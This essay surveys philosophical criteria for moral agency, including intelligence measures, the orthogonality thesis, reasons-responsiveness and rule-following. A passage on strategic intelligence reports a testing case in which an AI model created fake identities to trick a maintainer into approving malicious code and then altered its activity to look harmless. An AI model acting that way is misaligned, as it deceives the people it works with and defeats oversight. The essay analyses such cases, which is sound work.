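# Criteria for moral agency: why intelligence, rule-following and task success fall short, and what responsiveness to reasons adds

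## What a moral agent is

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adults are the standard example. If an adult breaks a promise, other people can ask her why, blame her if her answer is poor and expect better next time, but nobody treats a storm that way. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) gives the example of a wrecked house. Whether anyone did wrong depends on whether a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being wrecked it.

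Philosophers disagree about what makes adults, unlike storms and giraffes, moral agents. Followers of Immanuel Kant point to reason, followers of David Hume to emotion, and followers of Aristotle to a trained character, which they consider a practical skill. A typical adult has all three, so the disagreement matters mainly for beings that have only some of them. The usual hard cases are young children, adults with psychopathy (a condition marked by a lack of empathy), animals, companies and AI systems.

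### Acting, moral agency and moral patiency

People often confuse three questions about any such case: whether the thing acts at all, whether it is a moral agent, and whether it is a moral patient, meaning a being that others can wrong or whose interests count morally.

In a very broad sense, anything that causes a change acts, as acid acts on metal, but philosophers usually mean something narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception makes intentional action the basic notion. If someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because it came about through something she did intentionally. The standard theory adds that an event is an intentional action if the right mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) cause it in the right way.

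Other accounts require much less. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, mentions theories of minimal agency on which bacteria and simple learning programs count as agents because their behaviour aims at goals or conforms to norms. She thinks that moral agents probably need at least minimal agency, but that they also need to be able to act intentionally, partly because it is hard to see how something without beliefs could have obligations.

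Whether a chess program counts as an agent depends on the theory of agency. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we may ascribe mental states, and agency with them, wherever doing so yields successful predictions. A player who assumes that the program wants to protect its queen will predict many of its moves correctly, so by Dennett's standard the program is an agent. Most defenders of the standard theory also require the program to have internal states that really represent the position and the goal, and we cannot tell from its moves alone whether it does. On either theory, the program has no grasp of right and wrong, so it is not a moral agent on any ordinary account. There is also no particular reason to think that switching it off wrongs it.

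The first question is again open for a dog. Donald Davidson, whose work underlies the standard theory, thought that beliefs and desires require language, which would mean that dogs do not act intentionally. Others reply that we are justified in ascribing such states to an animal when they best explain its behaviour. Moral theories disagree on the third question. In the encyclopedia entry *Moral agents*, Haksar (1998) contrasts utilitarians, who hold that we owe consideration to every being with feelings, with Kantians, who hold that we owe it only to persons and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons. Neither view implies that a dog that bites deserves blame.

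An infant is the clearest case of a moral patient that is not a moral agent. Nearly everyone agrees that a baby can be wronged. A slightly older child who takes a toy from another plainly acts, but toddlers, as Semler says, lack moral concepts and so are not yet moral agents. A company might be a moral agent that is not a moral patient. It signs contracts and closes factories, and people say that it ought not to have closed them, but as Haksar notes in his entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), it suffers only in the sense that its members do.

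Whether there can be a moral agent that is not a patient is disputed. Most philosophers assume that there cannot, so that moral agents form a smaller group within the larger group of patients. Haksar agrees, unless one uses "moral agent" in a weak sense that takes in robots and corporations. Semler leaves the question open, for a reason that is worth spelling out. Suppose that all and only sentient beings, those that can feel pleasure and pain, are moral patients. It follows that every moral agent is a patient only if sentience is also necessary for moral agency, and that second premise needs an argument of its own. (Semler rejects it.)

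### Three definitions and where they come apart

Haksar's shortest definition of moral agents is "those agents expected to meet the demands of morality". In the longer version, they are accountable for at least some of their conduct and have moral duties, and are "therefore" open to praise and blame. The longer version depends heavily on that inference. Himma makes the same inference in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), holding that whatever is subject to moral standards is accountable under them, and regards it as comparatively uncontroversial.

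Haksar himself gives a case that challenges the step, because it involves a moral demand without desert. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), he writes that we tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may even punish it if that does some good, but we do not think it deserves to suffer for what it did. One could answer that the words addressed to the child are only training, and Haksar does think that children acquire moral sentiments partly by taking part in such talk. His own solution is to distinguish a weak sense of moral agency from a strong one. The weak sense, which he connects with Hume, requires only that good or bad conduct reflect the agent's character. The strong, Kantian sense requires an enduring self with free will and an inner life, and only agents of this kind can deserve to suffer for their wrongs as a matter of cosmic fairness.

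Gary Watson defines moral agents by ability. They "can, to a significant extent, act effectively and competently in moral matters" (quoted in Semler). He adds that they are autonomous (self-governing) and accountable (answerable to others). His definition and Haksar's can differ on who counts as a moral agent. For example, an adult with psychopathy may know the law well but have no feeling for why cruelty matters. Other people expect him to meet the demands of morality, but if his condition makes him incompetent in moral matters, he is at best a doubtful case under Watson's definition.

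Semler also finds an ambiguity in Watson's definition. Autonomy and accountability might matter because an agent needs them to be competent, or they might be parts of moral agency in their own right. A machine might handle moral matters superbly without governing itself or being able to answer to anyone. It would count as a moral agent if autonomy and accountability matter only as means to competence, but not if they are parts of moral agency.

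Semler's article defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action". Roughly, it can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for its actions. The word "source" excludes things that merely pass on someone else's decision. A speed bump protects children, but the people who put it there are the source of that protection. The definition is more demanding than Haksar's weak sense. Unlike Watson's, it does not mention acting well, so someone who sees the moral reasons and acts badly anyway is just as much a source of moral action as someone who acts well. The definition also combines two abilities that an agent might not have together, which Semler separates in her thesis. There, a "deontic" moral agent can do wrong, and a "responsible" moral agent can also bear responsibility for it.

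She counts eight things that writers have meant by the term: being expected to meet moral standards, having obligations, being accountable, being open to praise and blame, having moral worth (roughly, deserving credit for an action), acting competently, being autonomous and being answerable. Two people can therefore agree about what a machine is like and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent, because they use the term differently. Some engineers have added another meaning by using "artificial moral agent" for any system that behaves acceptably in situations with moral stakes, whether or not it is a moral agent in the philosophers' sense.

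### Normative reasons and acting for them

Semler's definition relies on the idea of acting from moral reasons, and the word "reason" also has several senses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. If the second reason is stronger, the speaker ought to keep quiet. Philosophers mostly take normative reasons to be facts, which can bear on what someone ought to do even if she does not notice them. A motivating reason is the consideration someone actually acts on.

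An agent can do exactly what a good reason supports without acting for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but the minister is corrupt and introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. She acts in accordance with the good reason, but not for it. Someone who knew only that the tax had become law could not tell whether she had introduced it to reduce obesity or to help her husband's company.

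Shakespeare's Othello makes the opposite mistake: he acts on what he takes to be a reason when there is none. He kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her supposed infidelity cannot count in favour of anything (leaving aside whether infidelity could ever count in favour of killing). His false belief explains the killing.

A thermostat can act in accordance with a reason without acting for that reason. When a child is shivering, there is a reason to turn up the heating, and a thermostat will turn it up, but it responds to the temperature and would do the same in an empty room. To act for a reason, an agent has to be guided by it. Philosophers disagree about how much guidance requires. Some say that the agent must know the relevant fact, because otherwise a match between the fact and the action is luck. Suppose a man sees that a stopped clock shows five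 and leaves for his five o'clock appointment, and it happens to be five. On this view, the fact that it was five did not guide him, because he didn't know it. Other philosophers think that believing the fact is enough.

Philosophers also dispute whether the agent must see the consideration as a reason. Warren Quinn imagined someone who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing in favour of doing so. This person does not seem to be acting for a reason, which suggests that acting for a reason includes taking something to count in favour of the action. Critics object that animals and small children seem to act for reasons without having any such thought. The answer affects how many beings could qualify as moral agents. If the thought is required, and dogs and infants cannot have it, they never act for reasons, moral or otherwise. If being guided by a consideration is enough, a dog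 that lies down beside a crying child because the child is distressed may be acting for a moral reason, and we need another explanation for why we do not blame it for walking away.

### Criteria and tests, necessary and sufficient conditions

Semler asks readers to imagine that an extraterrestrial, TJ, lands on Earth. TJ speaks English and gets on with people, but scientists cannot yet work out how TJ functions inside. Before TJ goes free, a group of philosophers has to decide whether TJ is a moral agent. They need a criterion for what moral agency consists in and a test that supplies evidence that TJ meets it. The two differ as a fever differs from a high reading on a thermometer. There can be a good criterion with no good test for it. A test that works on human beings can also fail on TJ, because in human beings the behaviour and whatever produces it normally go together.

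Semler wants every criterion to be testable in principle, though she allows that the tests may not exist yet. She does not think this makes the Moral Turing Test, which compares a machine's moral answers with a person's, an adequate test of moral agency. Someone might object that moral agency depends on something no test could detect. Semler replies that nobody could then tell whether any new being is a moral agent, whichever theory they held. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it does not show that the objector is wrong, and she accepts that an untestable requirement would be a limit of her method.

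The other distinction is between necessary and sufficient conditions. A being must meet every necessary condition to be a moral agent, and meeting a sufficient condition is enough to make it one. The ability to act is necessary but not sufficient, since toddlers can act but are not moral agents. Several conditions can be jointly sufficient even when none is sufficient alone.

When arguments about hard cases go wrong, they usually miss one of these two distinctions. Someone who infers from a program's skilful planning that it is a moral agent treats a condition that is at most necessary as sufficient. The opposite mistake comes from relying on human beings as the only agreed example. Adults are self-conscious, reflect on their own thinking and have moral emotions. These features may well be part of what is sufficient for moral agency in them, but, as Semler warns, that does not make any of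 them necessary for every possible moral agent. Someone who thinks a run of good answers settles whether something is a moral agent mistakes evidence of moral agency for moral agency itself.

Some philosophers hold that membership of the moral community depends on the relationships others have with a being, rather than on its capacities. Others hold that existing members decide who belongs. Most of these philosophers are discussing moral patiency, but their views can also be applied to moral agency. Semler replies to the first group that although more people now keep pigs as pets and regard them as mattering morally, they can form such relationships because of what pigs are like, so the capacities explain the relationships. She adds that societies have often excluded oppressed groups from the moral community on the ground that they could not stand in the right relationships to its members.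 To the second group, she replies that a principled decision has to apply the same grounds to every candidate, and that those grounds will be capacities. Her argument seems right, but it leaves open whether one of the relevant capacities is the ability to take part in certain relationships, such as those that involve giving and accepting blame.

The main candidate criteria are the following. Their defenders offer some of them as sufficient and others only as necessary.

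- Intelligence: a moral agent is a being that solves problems and pursues its goals well enough across many kinds of situation.
- Rule-following: a moral agent is a being that reliably obeys the correct moral rules.
- Good behaviour: a moral agent is a being whose words and actions match those of a morally decent person.
- Reasons-responsiveness: a moral agent recognises reasons, moral ones included, and lets them change what it does.
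- Moral understanding: a moral agent has moral concepts and grasps why an act is wrong, beyond knowing that it is.
- Phenomenal consciousness: a moral agent has subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be that agent.
- Autonomy: a moral agent governs itself, and its actions come from values or ways of deciding that are its own.
- Accountability: a moral agent is a being from which others can justifiably demand an answer, and which they can justifiably praise or blame.

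## Why problem-solving and strategic intelligence are not enough

Intelligence is the criterion for moral agency that people already know how to test. If a machine plans, bargains and solves problems that defeat most adults, it can seem odd to deny it the moral agency we grant an ordinary eighteen-year-old. Whether we can infer moral agency from intelligence depends on what measures of intelligence include. One definition makes this easy to check because it is a formula that applies to any agent.

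### What success-based measures count

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared psychologists' definitions and found a common core, which they put as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns sending signals. The agent sends an action. The environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers use the same framework in reinforcement learning, where they train a system by rewarding some of its outputs. The agent's universal intelligence is then:

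Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of signals.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The cap keeps totals finite, so nobody has to choose a rate at which later rewards lose value.
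- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has low complexity, because a very short program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

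Simple environments therefore count most. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10 is relying on this principle, since a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

The formula mostly gives the results one would hope for. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels only at chess, which has little weight in the formula, and fails in nearly every other environment. It scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, scores highest. Luck does not raise an agent's score, because the formula uses expected reward.

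Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer the score as a definition of intelligence that practical tests can only approximate. The weights also depend on which universal computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter expect any reasonable choice to have only a small effect on complexity, but *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial". The choice matters because a shift of ten bits in K changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

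The reward is the important term for moral agency. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave open what causes it, which lets the definition cover every goal. Suppose an agent advises ten customers about their savings in each of two environments. In the first, it receives a reward of 0.1 for each customer who leaves with a suitable plan, and in the second, it receives 0.1 for each customer it tricks into signing the savings away. Suppose also that the shortest program for each environment is 10 bits long. Simulating real customers would take a far longer program, but a small number keeps the arithmetic simple. Each environment then has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024.

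| Agent | Expected reward where help pays | Expected reward where fraud pays | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8/1,024, about 0.0008 |
| Swindler | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8/1,024, about 0.0008 |
| Opportunist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6/1,024, about 0.0016 |

If the honest adviser and the swindler do equally well everywhere else, they are equally intelligent by this definition. The opportunist, who helps where helping is rewarded and cheats where cheating is rewarded, scores higher than both. Even if the honest adviser served all ten customers perfectly, its contribution would rise only to 1/1,024, so within these two environments it cannot match the opportunist without cheating. This counts against treating a high score as a sign of moral agency, but not against the formula as a definition of intelligence, since a swindler can be intelligent.

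The formula also leaves out how the agent arrives at its actions. Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's internal workings, and they note that π could even be a human pressing buttons. A person who thinks about every move gets the same score as an enormous lookup table that produces the same moves with the same probabilities, because both are the same π. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about agency in general. It cites agents that aim to keep many courses of action open, which can perform as well as agents that maximise reward even though very different mechanisms drive them. If moral agency requires acting for moral reasons, not merely doing what they support, then a measure that ignores mechanisms cannot detect it.

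Intelligence still matters, because a moral agent needs some ability to predict what other people will object to. An agent with a very high score would have to learn this wherever its reward depended on their approval, and it might predict their objections better than they could themselves. (Whether more capable AI systems also do better on tests of moral reasoning is an empirical question.) But someone can predict that people will condemn an act, as a forecaster predicts rain, without seeing anything about the act as a reason not to do it.

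### Goal-directed behaviour as minimal agency

Success at reaching goals might still be enough for minimal agency, which moral agents probably need. Accounts differ on what minimal agency requires.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set three conditions for agency in *Defining Agency*. The first is individuality, which means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings, whatever boundary an observer might draw. The second is asymmetry, which means that the system itself regulates its exchanges with the environment. The third is normativity, which means that it regulates them according to non-moral norms that come from what it needs to keep existing. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It maintains its own membrane, it swims where a speck of dust would drift, and it can go wrong, because it will starve if it swims the other way.

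This account separates agency from intelligence. A bacterium counts as an agent although it can solve very few problems. Large language models can solve a great many, but Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions to current models and concluded that they are not agents. A model does not have to sustain itself through what it writes.

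Patrick Butlin's account makes it easier for machines to count as agents. In supervised learning, engineers show a system examples of correct outputs, and it learns to reproduce the pattern. In reinforcement learning, the system tries outputs and receives rewards. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that only reinforcement learning produces agents. Both kinds of system learn to give different outputs for different inputs, but reinforcement learning is also sensitive to what an output is good for. A system trained by reinforcement can make a move because of the situation the move will bring about later, whereas an image classifier does not label a photograph "cat" because of the label's effects.

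Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that we may reasonably describe some reinforcement learners as acting for reasons. These learners use a model of their environment to search ahead through possible sequences of actions. For example, a chess program might search ahead, find that it will lose its queen unless it moves her, and move her. The threat to the queen counts in favour of the move, and it also guides the program through the search. If Butlin is right, an agent with this kind of strategic skill has much of what moral agency requires, because it can act for reasons and the thermostat could not.

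This kind of agency is not enough for moral agency, because the program's reasons all concern what will win the game. Suppose its opponent is a child who will be miserable if she loses again. An adult player might see this as a reason to go easy on her, but the program cannot take it into account unless someone includes her misery in the model and attaches a reward to preventing it. Butlin's argument is consistent with this, since he is explaining a form of agency, not moral agency.

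Stricter accounts of agency have the same problem. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, criticize the usual definitions for relying mainly on autonomy and goal-directedness. They also require an agent's actions to rest on beliefs and desires, follow coherently from a model of the world, and have causes that an observer can trace. A competent burglar meets all these requirements, but so could a system whose desires had never included anything of moral importance.

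Researchers also dispute whether agency is a fact about a system at all. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, so whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the frame one chooses. Kagan and colleagues object that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. If Abel and colleagues are right, pointing out that a machine pursues goals could not settle whether it deserves blame, because it might pursue them in one frame and not in another.

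Luciano Floridi has drawn the opposite lesson from the success of AI. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. A dishwasher cleans plates without doing anything like what a person does at the sink, and on his view a language model produces text in a similarly alien way. As Fourie explains, Floridi does not require agents to have beliefs and desires, as the standard theory does. He treats agency as a matter of degree: it starts with interactivity, and more sophisticated agents add autonomy and adaptability. (Floridi and Sanders have also built an account of moral agency on these features.)

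Floridi's disagreement with Legg and Hutter is partly about what "intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter define it as success across environments, whatever produces that success, while Floridi reserves the word for something closer to human understanding and calls the machine's success agency. On either definition, a machine can succeed without understanding. Floridi may underrate current models, whose internal workings researchers still debate, but their success alone does not show that they understand what they write.

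In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) values Floridi's description but thinks it leaves out the main point, which is that a language model lacks a position in a practice where others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions and withdraw trust. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position. His view explains why better performance would not bring a model closer to having one, since a position is not a capability. But it also inherits the problem that Semler raised for relational views, because societies have wrongly refused such a position to oppressed groups.

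### Skill at reaching ends does not settle which ends count

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom called the general claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a machine far cleverer than any human whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Legg and Hutter's framework makes the thesis plausible for intelligence in this sense, because one can change what produces the reward without changing the method of planning.

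The "almost" is needed because a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and an agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, and does not predict which goals the systems people build will have.

The thesis implies that a clever agent may have terrible goals, but this alone does not show that intelligence is insufficient for moral agency. A clever person with terrible goals is normally a moral agent, which is why we blame him. The argument also needs the premise that an agent can be excellent at reaching its ends and still be unable to treat anything as a reason unless it bears on those ends.

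AIXI shows that this is at least conceivable. The fact that a customer will lose her home can enter its calculations only as evidence about future reward. If her losing her home is a moral reason not to cheat her, AIXI cannot act for that reason, however high its score. The case is less clear if engineers make the customer's welfare itself the source of the reward. AIXI would then go to great lengths to protect her home. Human concern for others also has causes, in evolution and upbringing, and we don't discount it for that reason. If there is a difference, it is probably that a person can come to think she was brought up to care about the wrong things, while AIXI cannot judge its reward to be mistaken.

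John Rawls made the same distinction in political philosophy, between the rational and the reasonable. Rational agents choose effective means and put their own ends in order, while reasonable agents are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do. In ordinary speech, we might say that an offer was perfectly rational given the bidder's strong position, but still quite unreasonable. Merely rational agents need not be selfish, since they may care deeply about their families or their country. But according to Rawls, they "fail to recognize the independent validity of the claims of others". A stranger's claim matters to them only if it affects something they already care about.

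The two sides of the distinction correspond to what Rawls called the two moral powers. The first, a sense of justice, is the capacity to understand and apply principles of justice, and normally to be moved to act from them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of one's own good. Rawls thought full members of a society need both. People without the first could not be relied on to keep fair terms, and people without the second would have no ends of their own to advance by cooperating.

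Success-based intelligence does not include the first of these powers, or all of the second. The second power covers forming and revising one's ends, but the agent in Legg and Hutter's framework always has the same end, to maximise reward. They describe this goal as flexible in a broad sense, since an environment can attach reward to anything, but then any change in the agent's ends comes from the environment rather than the agent.

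In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could in principle have the two powers, even without any feelings, and that it would then count as a person on Rawls's political conception. They credit leading models with considerable skill in applying moral principles to new cases, but they do not think that current systems have the powers. They also do not expect the powers to emerge on their own as systems become more capable, because someone would have to design a system to have them in a stable form.

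The difficult part of the first power is acting from principles of justice, not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar interpret this as robustness. Someone who acts from the principles will keep fair terms even when the balance of power shifts, whereas someone who keeps them only while it suits him will defect. This captures much of what Rawls wanted, since he worried about societies held together by convenience, but it may be too generous as an account of motive. Among the mechanisms that could make an AI system's commitment robust, they list software that intercepts the system's unjust proposals before it can carry them out. Such software could make the system's conduct reliably just without giving it a just motive, as a constant guard can keep a thief from stealing without making him honest. They also suggest that researchers could look inside a system to see whether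 the principles motivate it, which seems closer to what the distinction requires.

Fourie describes a case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The Institute reported that during cyber-security testing, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats the deception as anecdotal evidence that AI systems can pursue useful goals that nobody programmed into them. If that is right, a system can be very good at pursuing an end without keeping to what people asked of it. This shows nothing about moral agency itself, because a system can stay within its authority without being a moral agent, as a thermostat does, and a moral agent, such as a conscientious employee, should sometimes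 exceed its authority.

### The rationalist reply

Rationalists in ethics think that the separation between skill and ends goes too far. They hold that a fully rational agent is already committed to morality, and that someone who sees this and still acts immorally is inconsistent. If they are right, any sufficiently rational agent would have moral obligations, whatever ends it started with.

In Immanuel Kant's version, reason requires us to act only on principles that we could will as universal laws. His example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and the man's plan would fail, so he cannot consistently will that everyone follow his policy. Critics accept that whatever justifies my act would justify anyone's in the same position, but they deny that Kant's requirement follows. A consistent egoist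 can hold that everyone has reason to pursue their own interests while hoping that other people do not succeed.

Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from the human ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it gives us a reason to act. To answer, we rely on some conception of who we are, such as a parent, a doctor or a friend. But these roles give us reasons only because we are beings who need reasons to act at all, so we must value that fact about ourselves, which Korsgaard calls our humanity. She then argues that reasons are public, in roughly the way that the meanings of words are, and that anyone who values her own humanity must therefore value everyone's. Most critics reject this last step. I can understand that your pain gives you a reason to want it to end without having a reason of my own to end it.

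Alan Gewirth's argument, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), is the most explicit, and he intended it to bind anyone who acts for any purpose whatever:

1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I need freedom and a basic level of well-being to pursue any purpose, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to take them away.
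4. My ground for claiming the right is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every other such agent has the same right.

The fourth step is fairly secure if the third is, but critics, among them Bernard Williams, mainly reject the third. If I need freedom, I will want others not to interfere with it and will resist them if they try, but I need not think they are obliged not to interfere. For example, two chess players each need the other to make mistakes, though neither thinks the other ought to make them.

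The three arguments fail at much the same step, when they move from what an agent must want or value from her own point of view to something that gives other people a claim on her. Rawls did not try to derive the reasonable from the rational. Philosophers still defend versions of all three arguments, so we can't say that the critics have refuted them, but none is secure enough to support the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be a moral agent.

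Even if Korsgaard or Gewirth is right that rational agents are committed to morality, it doesn't follow that intelligent agents will act morally. Bostrom anticipated this reply to his orthogonality thesis and pointed out that the thesis is about intelligence, meaning skill at prediction and planning, rather than rationality in some richer sense. Korsgaard's agents must be able to ask whether what they want is worth wanting, and Gewirth's must be able to make claims on others and see what those claims rest on. An agent can get the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence without doing either. Agents who are committed to morality can also fail to live up to it. Gewirth's wrongdoer contradicts himself but still does wrong, and on the rationalist view we can blame him because he had the capacity to know better.

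## Why following rules is not enough

If a very intelligent agent can still have terrible goals, an obvious remedy is to give it moral rules and make sure it follows them. Doctors and soldiers already work under codes of conduct, and engineers can build such a code into a machine. Under the rule-following criterion, a machine that reliably followed the right code would be a moral agent.

There are three objections to using rule-following as the criterion for moral agency. An agent can obey a correct rule for a reason that has nothing to do with morality. Rules also do not settle which cases they cover, so an agent needs something besides the rules to apply them. And there may be no complete set of correct rules to obey. Someone could accept any one of these objections and reject the others. For example, even if a code were complete and needed no interpretation, people could obey it only because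 they feared punishment.

### Obeying for the wrong reason

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child who would not notice being overcharged. His conduct conforms to duty, but Kant considers three possible motives for it. The shopkeeper might think he owes his customers honesty. He might be too fond of them to cheat them, though Kant sees no reason to assume this. Or he might know that a reputation for fair prices brings in trade. In that last case he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, and Kant holds that his honesty has no moral worth.

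The child gets a fair price either way, but Barbara Herman argued in a 1981 paper that the profit motive leads to the right action only by luck. If a tourist comes in who does not know the usual price and will never return, the motive that made the shopkeeper honest with the child gives him a reason to cheat the tourist. His policy is to charge whatever pays best, which in a busy shop is usually the honest price.

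Kant also thinks that helping others out of sympathy, and enjoying it, has no moral worth. He thinks people who do this deserve praise and encouragement, but their help first has moral worth when grief has deadened their sympathy and they still help because they ought to. Many readers find this too harsh, but Herman defends part of it with the example of a man struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. Someone moved only by sympathy would help him carry it, even though the man is probably a thief.

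Nomy Arpaly's work on moral worth starts with Huckleberry Finn, who seems to be the shopkeeper's opposite. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up among slaveholders and believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets out to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck finds he cannot do it and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he reproaches himself for being too weak to do what he thinks was right.

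In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that a right action has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. On her reading, Huck has spent weeks listening to Jim's hopes and fears and has come to see him as a person much like himself, although he never concludes that slavery is wrong. This makes him reluctant to turn Jim in, and Jim's being a person is also what makes it right to protect him. Huck therefore deserves credit even though he believes he is doing wrong. He would deserve none if he had lied on a whim or out of fear of the men, and neither does the shopkeeper, who knows he is doing right.

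Kant could not accept this verdict, because Huck does not act from duty as Kant understands it. Paulina Sliwa (2016) similarly objects that someone who does the right thing without knowing it is right is still partly lucky to have done it. How lucky Huck was depends on how stable his concern for Jim is. If he would have protected Jim from other slave-catchers on other days, luck seems the wrong explanation, even if he could not have said what was guiding him.

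Both cases are awkward for the rule-following criterion. The shopkeeper keeps to a correct rule but earns no moral credit for it, while Huck earns credit even though he breaks the only rules he accepts. Huck's action agrees with a correct rule against helping slave-catchers, but he was not following that rule, because he had never heard of it and would have rejected it.

Philosophers have applied Kant's distinction to machines. James Moor used the term "explicit ethical agents" for systems that can represent the morally relevant features of a situation and base their decisions on them. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, places such systems somewhere between a person who acts from duty and Kant's shopkeeper. She mentions attempts to fit a prototype of the Roomba robotic vacuum cleaner with an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account. This robot steers round a ladybird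 because the ladybird is an animal, whereas the shopkeeper is not honest for the sake of honesty. But the robot has no will and no inclinations that could conflict with what it ought to do, so it never has to overcome a motive for killing ladybirds.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, think that the distinction between doing the right thing and doing it from the right motive makes no sense for machines. A millionaire politician who gives to the poor may do it from kindness or for the photographs. A cash machine that pays out the right sum acts from no motive at all, because it can only follow its algorithm, so they would call it reliable rather than honest. This is clearly right about cash machines. They extend the argument to much more flexible systems, including those that Moor had in mind, because they say these too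 can only follow an algorithm. Whether that step works depends on what it means for a system that has learned from examples to follow an algorithm.

### What rules leave open

Even a perfectly motivated agent has to decide which cases a rule covers. Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are general, and that on some matters no general statement is correct for every case. A good judge decides a case the lawmaker did not foresee as the lawmaker would have done if present. Aristotle calls this equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone. In the *Rhetoric*, he gives the example of a law against wounding people with iron. A man who hits someone while wearing an iron ring is guilty by the wording of the law, but he has not done the kind of thing it was meant to punish.

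In the best-known modern example, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined in 1958 a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. The council could define a vehicle as "anything with wheels and a motor", but this would ban a child's motorised wheelchair, and somebody would still have to decide whether an electric scooter with a flat battery counts as having a motor. Hart later pointed out that rules for interpreting rules are also general, so they need interpretation too.

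Hart thought that a rule banning vehicles from a park could be applied to clear cases, at least, without appeal to its purpose. Lon Fuller replied the same year with the example of local patriots who want to put a working Second World War army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. An ambulance on its way to a heart attack is also clearly a vehicle, but its driver has to see that the reasons for the rule, such as quiet and safety, do not count against saving someone's life.

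Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) illustrates the problem with arithmetic. A teacher trains a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. He has taken the instruction to mean "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000 and so on", and every example he has seen fits this as well as it fits the ordinary meaning. Telling him to do the same as before does not help, because he thinks he is. If every rule needed an interpretation, each interpretation would need another. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that we see it in what trained people do when they obey the rule or go against it.

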